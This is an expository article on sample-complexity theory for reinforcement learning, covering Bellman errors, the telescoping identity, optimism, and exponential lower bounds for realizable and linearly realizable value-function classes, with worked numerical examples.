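# Generalisation guarantees for greedy policies in reinforcement learning: Bellman rank, bilinear classes and Bellman completeness

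## What does it mean for a greedy policy to generalise?

Reinforcement learning is the part of machine learning in which an algorithm makes a sequence of decisions in an environment, receives rewards, and searches for a way of acting that collects as much reward as possible. Many of these algorithms use a value function, which estimates the total reward that will follow each available action in each situation. The simplest way to use a value function is to always take the action with the highest estimated value. This rule is called the greedy policy of the value function.

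In a small environment, the value function can be a table with one entry per state-action pair. Each update changes only one entry, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, so the learner has to visit almost everything it needs to know about. Mahajan, in *Bilinear Classes*, a talk about the paper of the same name, puts the number of states in chess at about 10¹²³, too many for a table. Large problems need a restricted class of functions, such as linear functions of some features or neural networks of a fixed shape, so that experience in one state also changes the estimates for others. Here, a greedy policy generalises if it does well even though the learner has seen only a tiny fraction of the states.

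### The decision process

The standard model is the episodic Markov decision process. An episode lasts H steps, where H is called the horizon. Mahajan gives horizons of about 80 for chess, 150 for Go and 20,000 for the video game Dota 2. Every episode starts in the same state, s₀. At step h the learner observes the state sₕ, chooses one of A possible actions, aₕ, receives a reward rₕ and moves to a new state sₕ₊₁. The reward and next state are random, but their probabilities depend only on the step, the current state and the action. The learner does not know these probabilities and can learn about them only by playing episodes.

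A policy π is a rule that picks an action in each state at each step. Its value V^π(s₀) is the expected total reward of an episode under that rule. Qₕ^π(s, a) is the expected reward from step h onwards if the learner takes action a in state s and follows π afterwards, and Vₕ^π(s) is the same expectation when π picks the action at step h too. Q* and V* are the highest values any policy can reach, so V*ₕ(s) is the maximum of Q*ₕ(s, a) over actions. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (Foster and Rakhlin, 2023) gives the classical result that a single policy, the greedy policy of Q*, reaches these maxima in all states at once.

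The learner does not know Q*, so it works with a hypothesis class F, a set of candidate value functions. Each f in F assigns a number fₕ(s, a) to every step, state and action, and so has a greedy policy π_f. *Bilinear Classes* (Du, Kakade and colleagues, 2021) also allows a hypothesis to be a model of the environment, whose value function is the optimal one under that model. Realizability is the assumption that some f* in F satisfies f*ₕ(s, a) = Q*ₕ(s, a) at every step, state and action.

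An example with two steps and two actions, left and right, illustrates the definitions. At step 1 neither action gives a reward; left leads to state x and right leads to state y. At step 2 each action gives a reward of 1 with the probability in the table and 0 otherwise, and the episode ends. The class F has two members, Q* and a faulty function f.

| Step | State | Action | Next state | Expected reward | Q* | f |
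|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | s₀ | left | x | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 1 | s₀ | right | y | 0 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| 2 | x | left | end | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 2 | x | right | end | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 2 | y | left | end | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 2 | y | right | end | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The best policy goes left twice and has value 0.6. The greedy policy of f goes right twice because f assigns that path a value of 0.9, but the path's true value is 0.1. The class is realizable, and f is correct in four of its six entries.

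### Bellman errors and occupancy measures

The learner cannot compare f with Q*, but it can check whether f agrees with itself from one step to the next. The Bellman operator Tₕ makes this precise. It takes a value function g for step h+1 and returns one for step h:

(Tₕ g)(s, a) = E[ rₕ + maximum over a′ of g(sₕ₊₁, a′), given sₕ = s and aₕ = a ].

Tₕ fₕ₊₁ is the expected reward now plus the expected value, according to fₕ₊₁, of the next state if the learner acts greedily there. Q* satisfies Q*ₕ = Tₕ Q*ₕ₊₁ at every step, with all values after step H equal to zero. For any other function f, the difference fₕ − Tₕ fₕ₊₁ at a state and action is the Bellman error there. In the example, f has no Bellman error at step 1, because it assigns 0.9 to going right from s₀, the reward there is 0, and its highest value in y is also 0.9. Its only Bellman error is at step 2, for going right in y, where it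 assigns 0.9 but the expected reward is 0.1. This error also causes the wrong value at s₀.

With a huge state space the learner cannot check each state separately, so the theory works with averages. The occupancy measure dₕ^π(s, a) is the probability that policy π is in state s and takes action a at step h. A policy that goes left at s₀ nine times in ten has, at step 2, an occupancy of 0.9 on x and 0.1 on y. Jiang, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2016), in *Contextual Decision Processes with Low Bellman Rank are PAC-Learnable*, define the average Bellman error of f at step h under a roll-in policy π as

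𝓔(f, π, h) = E[ fₕ(sₕ, aₕ) − rₕ − fₕ₊₁(sₕ₊₁, aₕ₊₁) ],

where π chooses the actions before step h and π_f chooses the actions at steps h and h+1. The roll-in policy decides which states the average covers, and f's own greedy policy decides which action the test examines there.

For the faulty f at step 2, the average Bellman error depends entirely on the roll-in policy. It is 0 if that policy always goes left, 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 if it goes left nine times in ten, and 0.8 if it is π_f itself. Jiang and colleagues average the signed error, whereas many practical methods average its square. Positive and negative errors can cancel in a signed average, so a function 0.1 too high in x and 0.1 too low in y would have an average error of 0 under a policy that visits the two equally often.

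### The supervised benchmark

Supervised learning, where the learner predicts labels from examples, has a simple answer to how much data is needed to generalise. Suppose m examples are drawn independently from one fixed distribution, and each hypothesis f in a finite class F has a loss between 0 and 1 on each example. Let L(f) be the expected loss and L̂(f) the average loss over the m examples. The learner picks the hypothesis f̂ with the smallest L̂.

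For a single f that someone fixed before seeing the data, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of a misleading average:

P( |L̂(f) − L(f)| > u ) ≤ 2 exp(−2mu²).

This does not yet apply to f̂, because the learner chose f̂ by looking at the data, and out of many hypotheses it may have picked one that was merely lucky. The remedy is to ask for all the averages to be accurate at once. The chance that at least one of |F| events happens is at most the sum of their chances (the union bound), so the probability of any misleading average in the class is at most 2|F| exp(−2mu²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for u gives, with probability at least 1 − δ and for every f in F together,

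|L̂(f) − L(f)| ≤ √( ln(2|F|/δ) / (2m) ).

This property is uniform convergence, and the right-hand side is the generalisation error ε_gen(m). (Du and colleagues split the dependence on δ off into a separate factor; what remains for a finite class is of order √((1 + ln|F|)/m).) The rest takes one line. For any g in F,

L(f̂) ≤ L̂(f̂) + ε_gen(m) ≤ L̂(g) + ε_gen(m) ≤ L(g) + 2ε_gen(m),

where the middle step holds because f̂ has the smallest average loss. To come within ε of the best hypothesis, the learner needs 2ε_gen(m) ≤ ε, which means

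m ≥ 2 ln(2|F|/δ) / ε².

With a million hypotheses and ε = δ = 0.05, the formula gives 14,004 examples. With a trillion hypotheses, it gives 25,056. The result does not depend on the number of possible inputs. For infinite classes, other measures of size replace ln|F|, such as the number of dimensions in linear regression.

The logarithm arises because the same dataset can be used to test every hypothesis. In *Towards a Theory of Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, their notes on a lecture by Sham Kakade, Chaudhry and Ren call this data reuse. Their example is the ImageNet collection of labelled pictures, on which anyone can compute the loss of any classifier, even one devised after the pictures were collected.

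### Why the benchmark does not carry over

In reinforcement learning, uniform convergence still holds for a fixed distribution over states, actions, rewards and next states, so sample averages converge for all hypotheses at once. But the learner needs a guarantee for the distribution that its next policy will produce, which may be different.

Suppose the learner in the example has collected its data with a policy that always goes left at s₀. On those data f and Q* are identical, and no amount of further data from that policy can distinguish them. If the policy instead goes left nine times in ten, f's average Bellman error is 0.08, which passes a test with tolerance 0.1. The learner may then adopt f and follow its greedy policy. That policy always goes right, because f overrates y, the one state where f is wrong, and its loss is 0.5. The error was rare in the data because the old policy rarely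 visited y. Jiang and colleagues make the general point that a class simple enough to generalise well under a fixed data distribution can still be hard to learn with when the distribution depends on the learner's policy.

The learner can run π_f, see that it earns 0.1 where f predicted 0.9, and discard f. In a large problem, though, the next candidate may be wrong in some other state that no earlier policy reached, and so may the one after that. Realizability does not prevent this, and in some realizable problems every algorithm needs exponentially many episodes. Structural assumptions such as low Bellman rank help because they limit how many times a new policy can reveal an error that the earlier data did not.

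Li (2025), in *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, names two difficulties that supervised learning lacks. One is exploration, because the learner must collect informative data itself. The other is error amplification, because the learner must account for its own later errors when it chooses an action now. Both appear in the example, since the learner sees y only if it chooses to go there, and an error about step 2 spoils the choice at step 1. Both arise because the horizon is longer than one step. When H = 1, the learner does not affect the starting state, and the only information it lacks is the reward of the actions it did not take. It can get this information by trying actions at random, which multiplies the number of samples needed by a factor of A.

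The same trick works for longer horizons, but the number of episodes it needs grows exponentially with the horizon. If the learner takes every action at random, a fraction 1/A^H of its episodes will match any given policy at every step. By counting only those episodes, each with a weight of A^H, it can estimate the value of every policy from one dataset. Chaudhry and Ren give the resulting bound, due to Kearns, Mansour and Ng, of about A^H ln|F|/ε² episodes. As in supervised learning, the bound is logarithmic in |F|, and it doesn't depend on the number of states. One episode in four matches in the two-step example, but only about one in 10²⁴ matches with two actions and 80 steps.

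Much of the difficulty would disappear if the learner could start anywhere. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this idealised setting, called the generative model or simulator, in which the learner may query any state and action and receive a random next state. This separates learning from exploration, because the learner could sample the result of going right in y without first needing a reason to visit y, as it would when playing episodes.

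### The guarantee

The target of the theory is a statement about the policy that the learner returns at the end. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner returns a hypothesis f such that

V*(s₀) − V^{π_f}(s₀) ≤ ε.

Steier (2026), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, traces this "probably approximately correct" (PAC) form to Valiant's work on classification, which Strehl, Li and Littman adapted to decision processes. The failure probability δ allows for unlucky data, and ε allows for imprecision. In the example, f meets the target only if ε is at least 0.5. Both terms in the difference are true values, not f's predictions, so a function with many wrong numbers is acceptable if its greedy policy is good.

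The second half of the target is that the number of episodes, the sample complexity, should grow at most polynomially in H, 1/ε, ln|F| and a number d that measures the structure of the problem, and should not depend on the number of states. The definition of d varies with the assumption. It is the rank of a matrix in one case and the dimension of a feature vector in another. Jiang and colleagues also allow a polynomial dependence on the number of actions A, and the dependence on δ is only logarithmic.

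Without structural assumptions, sample complexity has to grow with the number of states. For ordinary tabular processes, Jiang and colleagues prove a lower bound of order SAH/ε², where S is the number of states. Requiring sample complexity to scale with ln|F| instead of |F| rules out running the greedy policy of every hypothesis in turn, averaging the rewards, and keeping the best. By the same Hoeffding argument, if total reward lies between 0 and 1, this method meets the accuracy target in any realizable problem, whatever the number of states and with no further assumption. But for a million hypotheses at ε = δ = 0.05, it takes 14,004 episodes each, or 14 billion in all. The aim is to reach the same accuracy without collecting separate episodes for each hypothesis.

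Papers scale rewards differently, which changes what a given ε means. Jiang and colleagues assume that the total reward of an episode is at most 1. Du and colleagues let each step's expected reward be as high as 1, so the total can reach H, and ε = 0.05 is then a smaller fraction of the range. Converting a bound of the form C/ε² from one convention to the other changes it by a factor of H², so the powers of H in theorems that use different conventions are not directly comparable.

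Using V* as the benchmark also depends on realizability. If F does not contain Q*, Jiang and colleagues compare the learner with the best greedy policy from the functions in F whose average Bellman error is zero under every roll-in by a greedy policy from F. This benchmark equals V* when F contains Q*. Li does not assume realizability and asks only that the learner compete with the best policy in a given class, even if that policy is poor.

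The guarantee covers the expected reward of the final policy. It does not cover the reward lost while learning (regret), the result of any single episode, or a change of environment. The learner trains in the same process in which its policy is evaluated, with the same start, transitions and rewards, so the policy generalises only across states and actions within that process. This is narrower than the ordinary sense, in which a trained agent generalises if it copes with a new game level or a different building. If the payoffs in x and y changed places after training, the bound on the loss would no longer apply. Jiang and colleagues cite Hallak and colleagues (2015) on contextual Markov decision processes as a separate setting, where fixed side information about each environment lets a learner carry over what it has learned to similar ones.

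## How does an error in a value function become a loss for its greedy policy?

The loss V*(s₀) − V^{π_f}(s₀) depends on the unknown V*, so a guarantee has to bound it in terms of the errors in f. The classical bound uses the largest error that f makes anywhere. The theory behind Bellman rank and bilinear classes instead uses the average error over the states that particular policies visit.

### The worst-case bound

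Suppose f is within ε of Q* everywhere, so that |fₕ(s, a) − Q*ₕ(s, a)| ≤ ε at every step, state and action. (Here ε is the error in f, not the allowed loss.) In state s at step h, let a* be the best action and b the action that π_f takes. Since π_f takes the action with the highest value under f, fₕ(s, b) ≥ fₕ(s, a*), and therefore

Q*ₕ(s, b) ≥ fₕ(s, b) − ε ≥ fₕ(s, a*) − ε ≥ Q*ₕ(s, a*) − 2ε.

One greedy action thus costs at most 2ε, provided the learner acts optimally afterwards. But it continues with π_f, so the losses of later steps come on top. Writing Lₕ(s) for V*ₕ(s) − Vₕ^{π_f}(s),

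Lₕ(s) ≤ 2ε + E[ Lₕ₊₁(sₕ₊₁), given sₕ = s and aₕ = b ].

There is no loss after step H, and each of the H steps adds at most 2ε, which gives

V*(s₀) − V^{π_f}(s₀) ≤ 2Hε.

The bound of 2Hε cannot be improved in general. Suppose that at every step one action earns 2ε more than the other and both lead to the same next state. If f rates the better action ε too low and the worse one ε too high, the two tie, so the greedy policy may take the worse action at all H steps and lose exactly 2Hε.

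Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, proved the corresponding result for tasks that never end, where rewards are discounted by a factor γ < 1 per step. They showed that π_f loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ) from any state. Let L be the largest loss from any state. At the state where it occurs, the greedy action loses at most 2ε and the discounted loss from the next state onwards is at most γL, so L ≤ 2ε + γL, which rearranges to the bound. The factor 1/(1 − γ) plays the role of the horizon, and equals 100 when γ = 0.99.

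If the learner approximates V* instead of Q* and chooses actions by looking one step ahead with a known model, the bound improves to 2γε/(1 − γ), because the error affects only the discounted value of the next state. Singh and Yee credit the result to a 1987 book by Bertsekas, whose version was looser by a factor of γ. Mastin and Jaillet note that others have found similar bounds for undiscounted finite-horizon problems.

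Singh and Yee caution that the theorem does not help find a good approximation, and that a small loss in discounted reward does not necessarily mean the policy comes close to succeeding at its task. With γ = 0.5, a reward of 1 twenty steps away has a discounted value of about one millionth, so a policy that never reaches it loses almost nothing by this measure.

### Why the largest error is the wrong quantity

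In a large state space the learner has no practical way to control the largest error. It usually fits f by regression, which makes the average squared error small over the states in its data. This is a much weaker guarantee than a limit on the error in every state, as Jiang and Xie (2025) point out in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, a survey of learning from a fixed dataset.

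Suppose f has an error of 1 in a single state, which the data distribution produces once in a million draws. That state adds 0.000001 to the average squared error. A sample of 14,004 examples, which was enough to choose among a million hypotheses in the supervised benchmark, has about a 1.4% chance of containing it. The largest error is still 1, so the worst-case bound is at least 2H, which is more than the total reward of any policy if each reward lies between 0 and 1.

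The largest error is also taken over states that make no difference to π_f. In the two-step example, let k be a function that agrees with Q* except in state y, where it assigns 0.9 to both actions. Its greedy policy goes left twice and loses nothing. But k's value for going right in y is off by 0.8, so the worst-case bound on its loss is 2 × 2 × 0.8 = 3.2. The faulty function f has the same largest error and the same bound, but its policy loses 0.5, the most any policy in the example can lose.

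### The telescoping identity

Jiang and colleagues avoid the largest error by changing the comparison. Write V_f(s₀) for the highest value that f assigns to an action in s₀. This is the total reward that f predicts for its own greedy policy. The difference between the prediction and what π_f really earns is

V_f(s₀) − V^{π_f}(s₀) = 𝓔(f, π_f, 1) + 𝓔(f, π_f, 2) + … + 𝓔(f, π_f, H).

The roll-in policy in every term is π_f itself, so the right-hand side involves only states that π_f visits. The proof is a cancellation. With two steps, and π_f choosing every action, the sum is

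E[ f₁(s₀, a₁) − r₁ − f₂(s₂, a₂) ] + E[ f₂(s₂, a₂) − r₂ ].

The two f₂ terms cancel and leave f₁(s₀, a₁), which is V_f(s₀), minus the expected total reward of π_f. With more steps, each of f₂ to f_H appears once with a minus sign and once with a plus sign. These terms cancel because the same policy generates the next state at one step and the current state at the following step. With another roll-in policy, the averages would cover different states and the terms would not cancel.

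The identity holds for any f and does not assume realizability. For the faulty f, the prediction exceeds the true reward by 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, which equals the sum of its Bellman errors along the path its greedy policy takes, 0 at step 1 and 0.8 at step 2. For k, the prediction and the reward are both 0.6, and the errors on its path are zero. Its Bellman errors for going right at s₀ and for both actions in y are not part of the sum because those actions are off its path.

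Jiang and colleagues contrast this equality with earlier results, most of which are inequalities that use the largest error to handle a mismatch between distributions. They get an equality because they compare the reward of π_f with V_f and not with V*. The learner can easily estimate the quantities by running π_f and averaging, and it needs no union bound over F because it fixed f before collecting these episodes. If the errors add up to 0.8 over H steps, at least one step must have an error of 0.8/H or more, so a wrong prediction always implies a measurable Bellman error at some step.

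### The performance difference lemma

Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, had earlier used the same cancellation to compare two policies. Their lemma relies on the advantage of an action, Aₕ^π(s, a) = Qₕ^π(s, a) − Vₕ^π(s), which is the gain from taking action a once and then going back to π. They state the lemma for discounted tasks. Its finite-horizon form, for any two policies π and π̃, is

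V^{π̃}(s₀) − V^π(s₀) = sum over h of E_{π̃}[ Aₕ^π(sₕ, aₕ) ],

where E_{π̃} means that π̃ chooses all the actions. To see why, replace Qₕ^π in each advantage by the reward plus the value of π from the next state. Each term becomes the expected value of rₕ + Vₕ₊₁^π(sₕ₊₁) − Vₕ^π(sₕ). The value terms cancel from one step to the next, and only the total reward of π̃ and the starting value of π remain.

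In the example, take π̃ to be the optimal policy π* and π to be π_f, the greedy policy of the faulty f. Going left at s₀ and then following π_f earns 0.6, because f is correct at x, while following π_f from s₀ earns 0.1, so the advantage at s₀ is 0.5. The two policies agree at x, so the advantage there is 0. The advantages sum to 0.5, which is the loss of π_f.

With π̃ = π*, the left-hand side of the lemma is the quantity that the learner has to make small. But the average is over the states that π* visits, and the learner does not know how to reach them. Kakade and Langford call this a measure mismatch. A policy can be far from optimal even if no action has a large advantage in the states it usually reaches. Their example is a chain of states with the goal at one end, where two of the three actions lead away from the goal and one leads towards it. With 50 states, a policy that acts at random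 takes about 10¹⁵ steps on average to reach the goal from the far end, and until then its data give no reason to prefer any action.

### What optimism adds

The telescoping identity averages over states that the learner can visit, but it measures the error of a prediction and not the loss. Optimism closes this gap. If f predicts at least the optimal value, V_f(s₀) ≥ V*(s₀), then

V*(s₀) − V^{π_f}(s₀) ≤ V_f(s₀) − V^{π_f}(s₀) = sum over h of 𝓔(f, π_f, h).

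The loss is now at most the sum of f's average Bellman errors on the states that π_f visits, and f may be wrong by any amount elsewhere. The condition requires f to be optimistic only at the start. The faulty f satisfies it, since 0.9 ≥ 0.6. Its loss of 0.5 is 0.3 below the error sum of 0.8 because f overestimates the optimal value at the start by 0.3.

A learner can ensure this without knowing V* if the class is realizable. It keeps every hypothesis that has passed its tests so far and selects the one with the highest prediction at s₀. Q* has no Bellman error under any roll-in policy, so accurate tests never remove it. The selected prediction is therefore at least V*(s₀). In the example, the learner selects f first and discards it after one round. It then selects Q*, finds no error and stops.

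Jiang and colleagues' algorithm OLIVE and Du and colleagues' algorithm BiLin-UCB both select hypotheses optimistically. For OLIVE, Jiang and colleagues prove a version that allows for sampling error. Let ε again be the allowed loss. Suppose the estimates of the predictions are accurate to ε/8 and the estimates of the Bellman errors to ε/(8H). Then in each round, as long as the target hypothesis survives, either the algorithm stops with a policy within ε of the best, or the policy it has just run has an average Bellman error of at least ε/(2H) at some step. This does not yet limit the number of rounds.

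### The loss without optimism

Jiang and colleagues also show how badly the Bellman test can fail when used alone. In every state, one action earns 0 and the other earns 1. A function that assigns 0 to everything rates the two actions equally; suppose that ties go to the action that earns 0. The greedy policy then earns nothing, as the function predicts, and the average Bellman error is 0 − 0 − 0 = 0 at every step. This is true under any roll-in policy, because the test uses only the action that the greedy policy would take at step h. Jiang and colleagues call such a function valid. Over H steps its policy earns 0 while the best policy earns H, and no amount of data from this test would rule the function out. An optimistic learner would still not choose it over Q*, since Q* predicts H at the start.

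Xie and Jiang (2020), in *Q* Approximation Schemes for Batch Reinforcement Learning*, give a bound that holds whether or not f is optimistic. They state it for discounted tasks and for comparison with any policy. With a finite horizon and π* as the comparison, it becomes

V*(s₀) − V^{π_f}(s₀) ≤ sum over h of E_{π*}[ (Tₕ fₕ₊₁ − fₕ)(sₕ, aₕ) ] + sum over h of E_{π_f}[ (fₕ − Tₕ fₕ₊₁)(sₕ, aₕ) ].

To derive it, split the loss into V* − V_f and V_f − V^{π_f}, all at s₀. By the telescoping identity, V_f − V^{π_f} equals the sum over the states of π_f. For V* − V_f, note that V_f(s₀) is at least f₁(s₀, a) for the action a that π* takes at s₀, because V_f(s₀) is the highest value. The same cancellation along the path of π* then gives

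V*(s₀) − V_f(s₀) ≤ sum over h of E_{π*}[ rₕ + fₕ₊₁(sₕ₊₁, aₕ₊₁) − fₕ(sₕ, aₕ) ].

Replacing fₕ₊₁(sₕ₊₁, aₕ₊₁) with maxₐ fₕ₊₁(sₕ₊₁, a) can only increase the right-hand side, and turns it into the sum over the states of π*.

The loss can therefore come from values that are too low where the optimal policy goes or too high where π_f goes. For the function that is 0 everywhere, the states π* visits contribute an error of 1 at each step and the states π_f visits contribute none, so the bound is H, which equals the loss.

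The two-step example can show the same failure. Let g agree with Q* except that it underrates x, assigning 0.1 to going left in x, 0 to going right in x, and 0.1 to going left at s₀. Its greedy policy goes right and then left, and earns 0.3, as g predicts. The errors of g on this path are zero, but the policy's loss is 0.3. On the path of π*, the error is 0 at step 1 and 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 at step 2, so the two-term bound is 0.5. The table compares g with the other two functions.

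| Function | True loss | Error sum, states of π* | Error sum, its own states | Two-term bound | 2Hε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f, overrates y | 0.5 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| g, underrates x | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| k, wrong only in y | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.2 |

The errors in the bound keep their signs and can cancel, as in any average Bellman error. Xie and Jiang stress this because analyses of methods that minimise squared errors usually take absolute values, which loses the cancellation.

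The two-term bound also grows only linearly with the horizon H. If every Bellman error of f is at most β in size, the loss is at most 2Hβ. The classical argument first converts Bellman errors into errors relative to Q*, which can grow by β with each remaining step, up to (H − h + 1)β at step h. Adding twice this amount over all steps gives H(H + 1)β. With H = 80 and β = 0.001, the two bounds are 0.16 and 6.48. Xie and Jiang note that the quadratic dependence does occur in approximate value iteration, which repeats a regression at each round and does not control the Bellman error of its final function.

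The learner can run π_f to estimate the sum of the errors on the states π_f visits, but it cannot do the same for π* because it does not know π*. Learners that work from a fixed dataset usually have to assume that the data cover the states that matter, an assumption called coverage. An optimistic learner does not need to estimate the errors on the states π* visits, because those errors are only used to bound V* − V_f, which optimism already makes zero or negative.

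## Why is it not enough that the class contains the optimal value function?

In a realizable problem an optimistic learner never discards Q*, but nothing so far limits how many wrong hypotheses it has to try first.

### A tree with one better path

Krishnamurthy, Agarwal and Langford (2016), in *PAC Reinforcement Learning with Rich Observations*, proved that the number of episodes needed can grow exponentially with the horizon even when F contains Q*. Jiang and colleagues restate the paper's example as a tree-shaped decision process. Each of the A actions leads deterministically to a different child, and after H actions the episode ends at one of A^H leaves. Only the last action earns a reward, which is 1 with probability 1/2 + ε at one leaf and 1 with probability 1/2 at every other leaf.

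The class F has one function for each leaf, which assigns 1/2 + ε to the actions on the path to that leaf and 1/2 to all other actions. Whichever leaf is better, its function is Q*, so the class is realizable. The class is also small by the standards of supervised learning, because ln|F| is only H ln A. With two actions and 80 steps, the supervised formula gives a sample size of 47,313 at ε = δ = 0.05.

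In the tree, however, a reward at one leaf gives the learner no information about which of the other leaves is the better one, and F adds only that exactly one leaf is better. The learner therefore faces a bandit problem in which it must find the best of A^H slot machines. Jiang and colleagues use the standard result that, when one of K machines is better by ε, any learner that plays fewer than K/(72ε²) times will, in some instance, pick a wrong machine with probability at least 1/3. For K = 2⁸⁰ and ε = 0.05, this bound is 6.7 × 10²⁴ episodes.

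Optimism does not help, because all the functions in F predict the same value at the root, 1/2 + ε, and the learner has no reason to try one before another. A wrong function has a Bellman error of ε at the last action on its own path, −ε at the better leaf, and zero everywhere else. The learner does not know where the better leaf is, so it follows the function's own path to one state at step H, where it can test only the A functions whose leaves hang from that state. Unless the better leaf also hangs there, all the other functions have zero Bellman error at that state, so the learner cannot rule them out and has to start again in another part of the tree.

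### The matching upper bound

No realizable problem is much harder than the tree, because a learner can always use the random-action method of Kearns, Mansour and Ng. For a hypothesis f, let X_f be A^H times the total reward of an episode if all its actions agree with π_f, and 0 otherwise. The average of X_f over episodes with uniformly random actions estimates V^{π_f}(s₀).

The number of episodes depends on how much X_f varies. Its range is A^H, and Hoeffding's inequality, which uses only the range, would give a bound of order A^{2H}. But X_f is almost always 0. If total reward is at most 1, the expectation of X_f² is at most A^{2H} × 1/A^H = A^H. Bernstein's inequality, which uses the variance, together with a union bound over F, then gives

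m of order A^H ln(|F|/δ) / ε².

This exceeds the lower bound of order A^H/ε² by a factor of about ln|F|, which is H ln A for the tree.

Kearns and colleagues originally worked with a simulator. *A View of the Certainty-Equivalence Method for PAC RL* (Kalyanakrishnan, Shah and Guguloth, 2025) describes their method. The learner draws one next state for each action from the starting state, then does the same from each of those states, until it has a tree of depth H. Every policy traces one path through this tree, and its reward on the path is an unbiased estimate of its value. One tree therefore serves the same purpose as one labelled example in supervised learning. For a million hypotheses at ε = δ = 0.05, the learner needs 14,004 trees, the same as the number of examples in the supervised benchmark. With two actions and ten steps, each tree takes 2,046 draws, so the total is about 29 million.

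*When is Agnostic Reinforcement Learning Statistically Tractable?* (2023) compares taking random actions with two other simple methods, running every policy in turn and exploring every state and action. Up to logarithmic factors, the number of episodes needed by the most efficient of the three is the smallest of A^H, the number of policies and the number of state-action pairs. In the tree, all three numbers are about A^H. The paper also shows that exponentially fewer episodes suffice for some policy classes, because the policies in them together produce few distinct trajectories.

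### Linear optimal values

The functions in the tree class have little in common, so one might hope that a more regular class would be easier. Suppose that the learner knows a feature map φ, which turns each step, state and action into a vector of d numbers, and that

Q*ₕ(s, a) = ⟨φₕ(s, a), θ*⟩

for an unknown vector θ*, where ⟨·,·⟩ is the inner product. Only d numbers are now unknown. When H = 1, the learner can sample about d well-chosen actions, fit θ* by least squares and find a near-optimal action with polynomially many samples, however many actions there are. Whether this extends to longer horizons was an open problem until Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári (2020), in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions*, proved that it does not.

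At most d unit vectors in d dimensions can be exactly orthogonal to each other, but by the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, about e^{γ²d/8} unit vectors can have pairwise inner products between −γ and γ. In their proof, Weisz and colleagues give each action a its own vector v_a from such a set and build θ* from the vector of one secret action, a*. The value of a* is then high, while the exponentially many other actions all have nearly the same, lower value.

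The process is again a tree, and a* is the best action in every state where a choice still matters. Taking a* earns a fixed reward and ends the useful part of the episode. Repeating an earlier action also ends it, with no reward. Any other action earns nothing and leads one level down, where the reward for a* is smaller. With γ = 1/5 and a long horizon, a* is worth about 0.53 at the root and every other action between 0.13 and 0.27. The learner can find a* by trying it, but there are about e^{d/200} actions. The only other information about a* comes from the random reward at the last step. Its mean is at most 2^{−H}/3 for actions other than a*, so the learner almost always sees 0.

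The result holds even with a simulator. The lower bound is min(e^{Ω(d)}, Ω(2^H)) queries. With the explicit constants in the proof, this is about 3 × 10²³ for H = 80 and d = 12,000.

In this example, the advantage of a* over other actions shrinks to the order of 2^{−H} at the last step, but the problem can be hard even when the gap between the best and second-best action does not shrink with H. *An Exponential Lower Bound for Linearly-Realizable MDPs with Constant Suboptimality Gap* (Wang, Wang and Kakade, 2021) shows that, even with a gap of at least 1/24 in every state, a learner that can only collect data by running episodes may need 2^{Ω(min(d, H))} of them to come within 0.05 of the optimal value.

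Their process also has a secret action a* and nearly orthogonal vectors, with γ = 1/6 and about e^{d/288} actions. It has one state for each action and a terminal state that pays nothing under the best action. In the state belonging to action b, suppose the learner takes an action c that is neither b nor a*. With probability p = ⟨v_b, v_c⟩ + 2γ, which lies between 1/6 and 1/2, it moves to the state of c, and otherwise it falls into the terminal state. The reward is −2γp, whatever a* is. The optimal value of the state of c is ⟨v_c, v_{a*}⟩ + 2γ, so

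Q*(b, c) = −2γp + p(⟨v_c, v_{a*}⟩ + 2γ) = p⟨v_c, v_{a*}⟩.

This is linear in v_{a*}, and its feature vector, p·v_c, does not depend on a*. The negative reward exactly cancels the part of the next state's value that would break the linearity. Before the last step, the learner gets information about a* only if it takes a*. The rewards at the last step do depend on a*, but in an 80-step episode the chance of reaching that step without falling into the terminal state is less than 2 × 10⁻²⁴.

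Both constructions need exponentially many actions, so a bound polynomial in d, H and A was still conceivable. Weisz, Szepesvári and György (2021), in *TensorPlan and the Few Actions Lower Bound for Planning in MDPs*, ruled this out. They replace the secret action with a secret corner of a cube in p dimensions, where p is about min(d^{1/4}, H^{1/2}). The optimal values are a fourth-degree polynomial in the corner's coordinates, so about p⁴ features make them linear. The learner still needs 2^{Ω(p)} simulator queries, and about p actions are enough for the proof. The bound also holds if V* is linear instead of Q*, or if both are linear in the states reachable from the start. (If both are linear in all states, a polynomial number suffices.)

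When the number of actions A is fixed, there is a planner that needs only polynomially many queries if V* is linear, or if Q* is linear and transitions are deterministic. The degree of the polynomial grows with A. This result leaves open the case of a linear Q* with random transitions and a fixed number of actions.

### Exceptions for linear Q*

If transitions and rewards are deterministic, it is enough for Q* to be linear. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Deterministic Systems with Value Function Generalization* (Wen and Van Roy, 2013) studies this case. Weisz and colleagues state its result as a guarantee that the learner acts suboptimally at most d times, however many episodes it plays.

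In a simple version of the argument, the learner rates each action at the highest value that any θ consistent with its measurements so far would give it, and takes the action with the highest rating. After the episode, it finds the last step at which the feature vector of its action was not a linear combination of those it had already measured. At all later steps, its ratings were exact for the actions it took and at least as high as the true values of the others, so the actions it took were optimal. The rewards from the step it found to the end of the episode therefore add up to exactly Q* at that step, which gives an equation for θ* that is independent of the earlier ones. There can be at most d such equations, and an episode that yields none was optimal throughout.

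This argument fails when rewards are noisy, because a single random reward no longer gives an exact equation. In the 2020 example, where only the last rewards are random, the learner would need about 2^H samples to see anything other than zeros. Deterministic rewards would not help in the first tree, because the functions in its class span about A^H dimensions. If one leaf gave a reward of 1 and all the others gave 0, the learner would still have to search the leaves.

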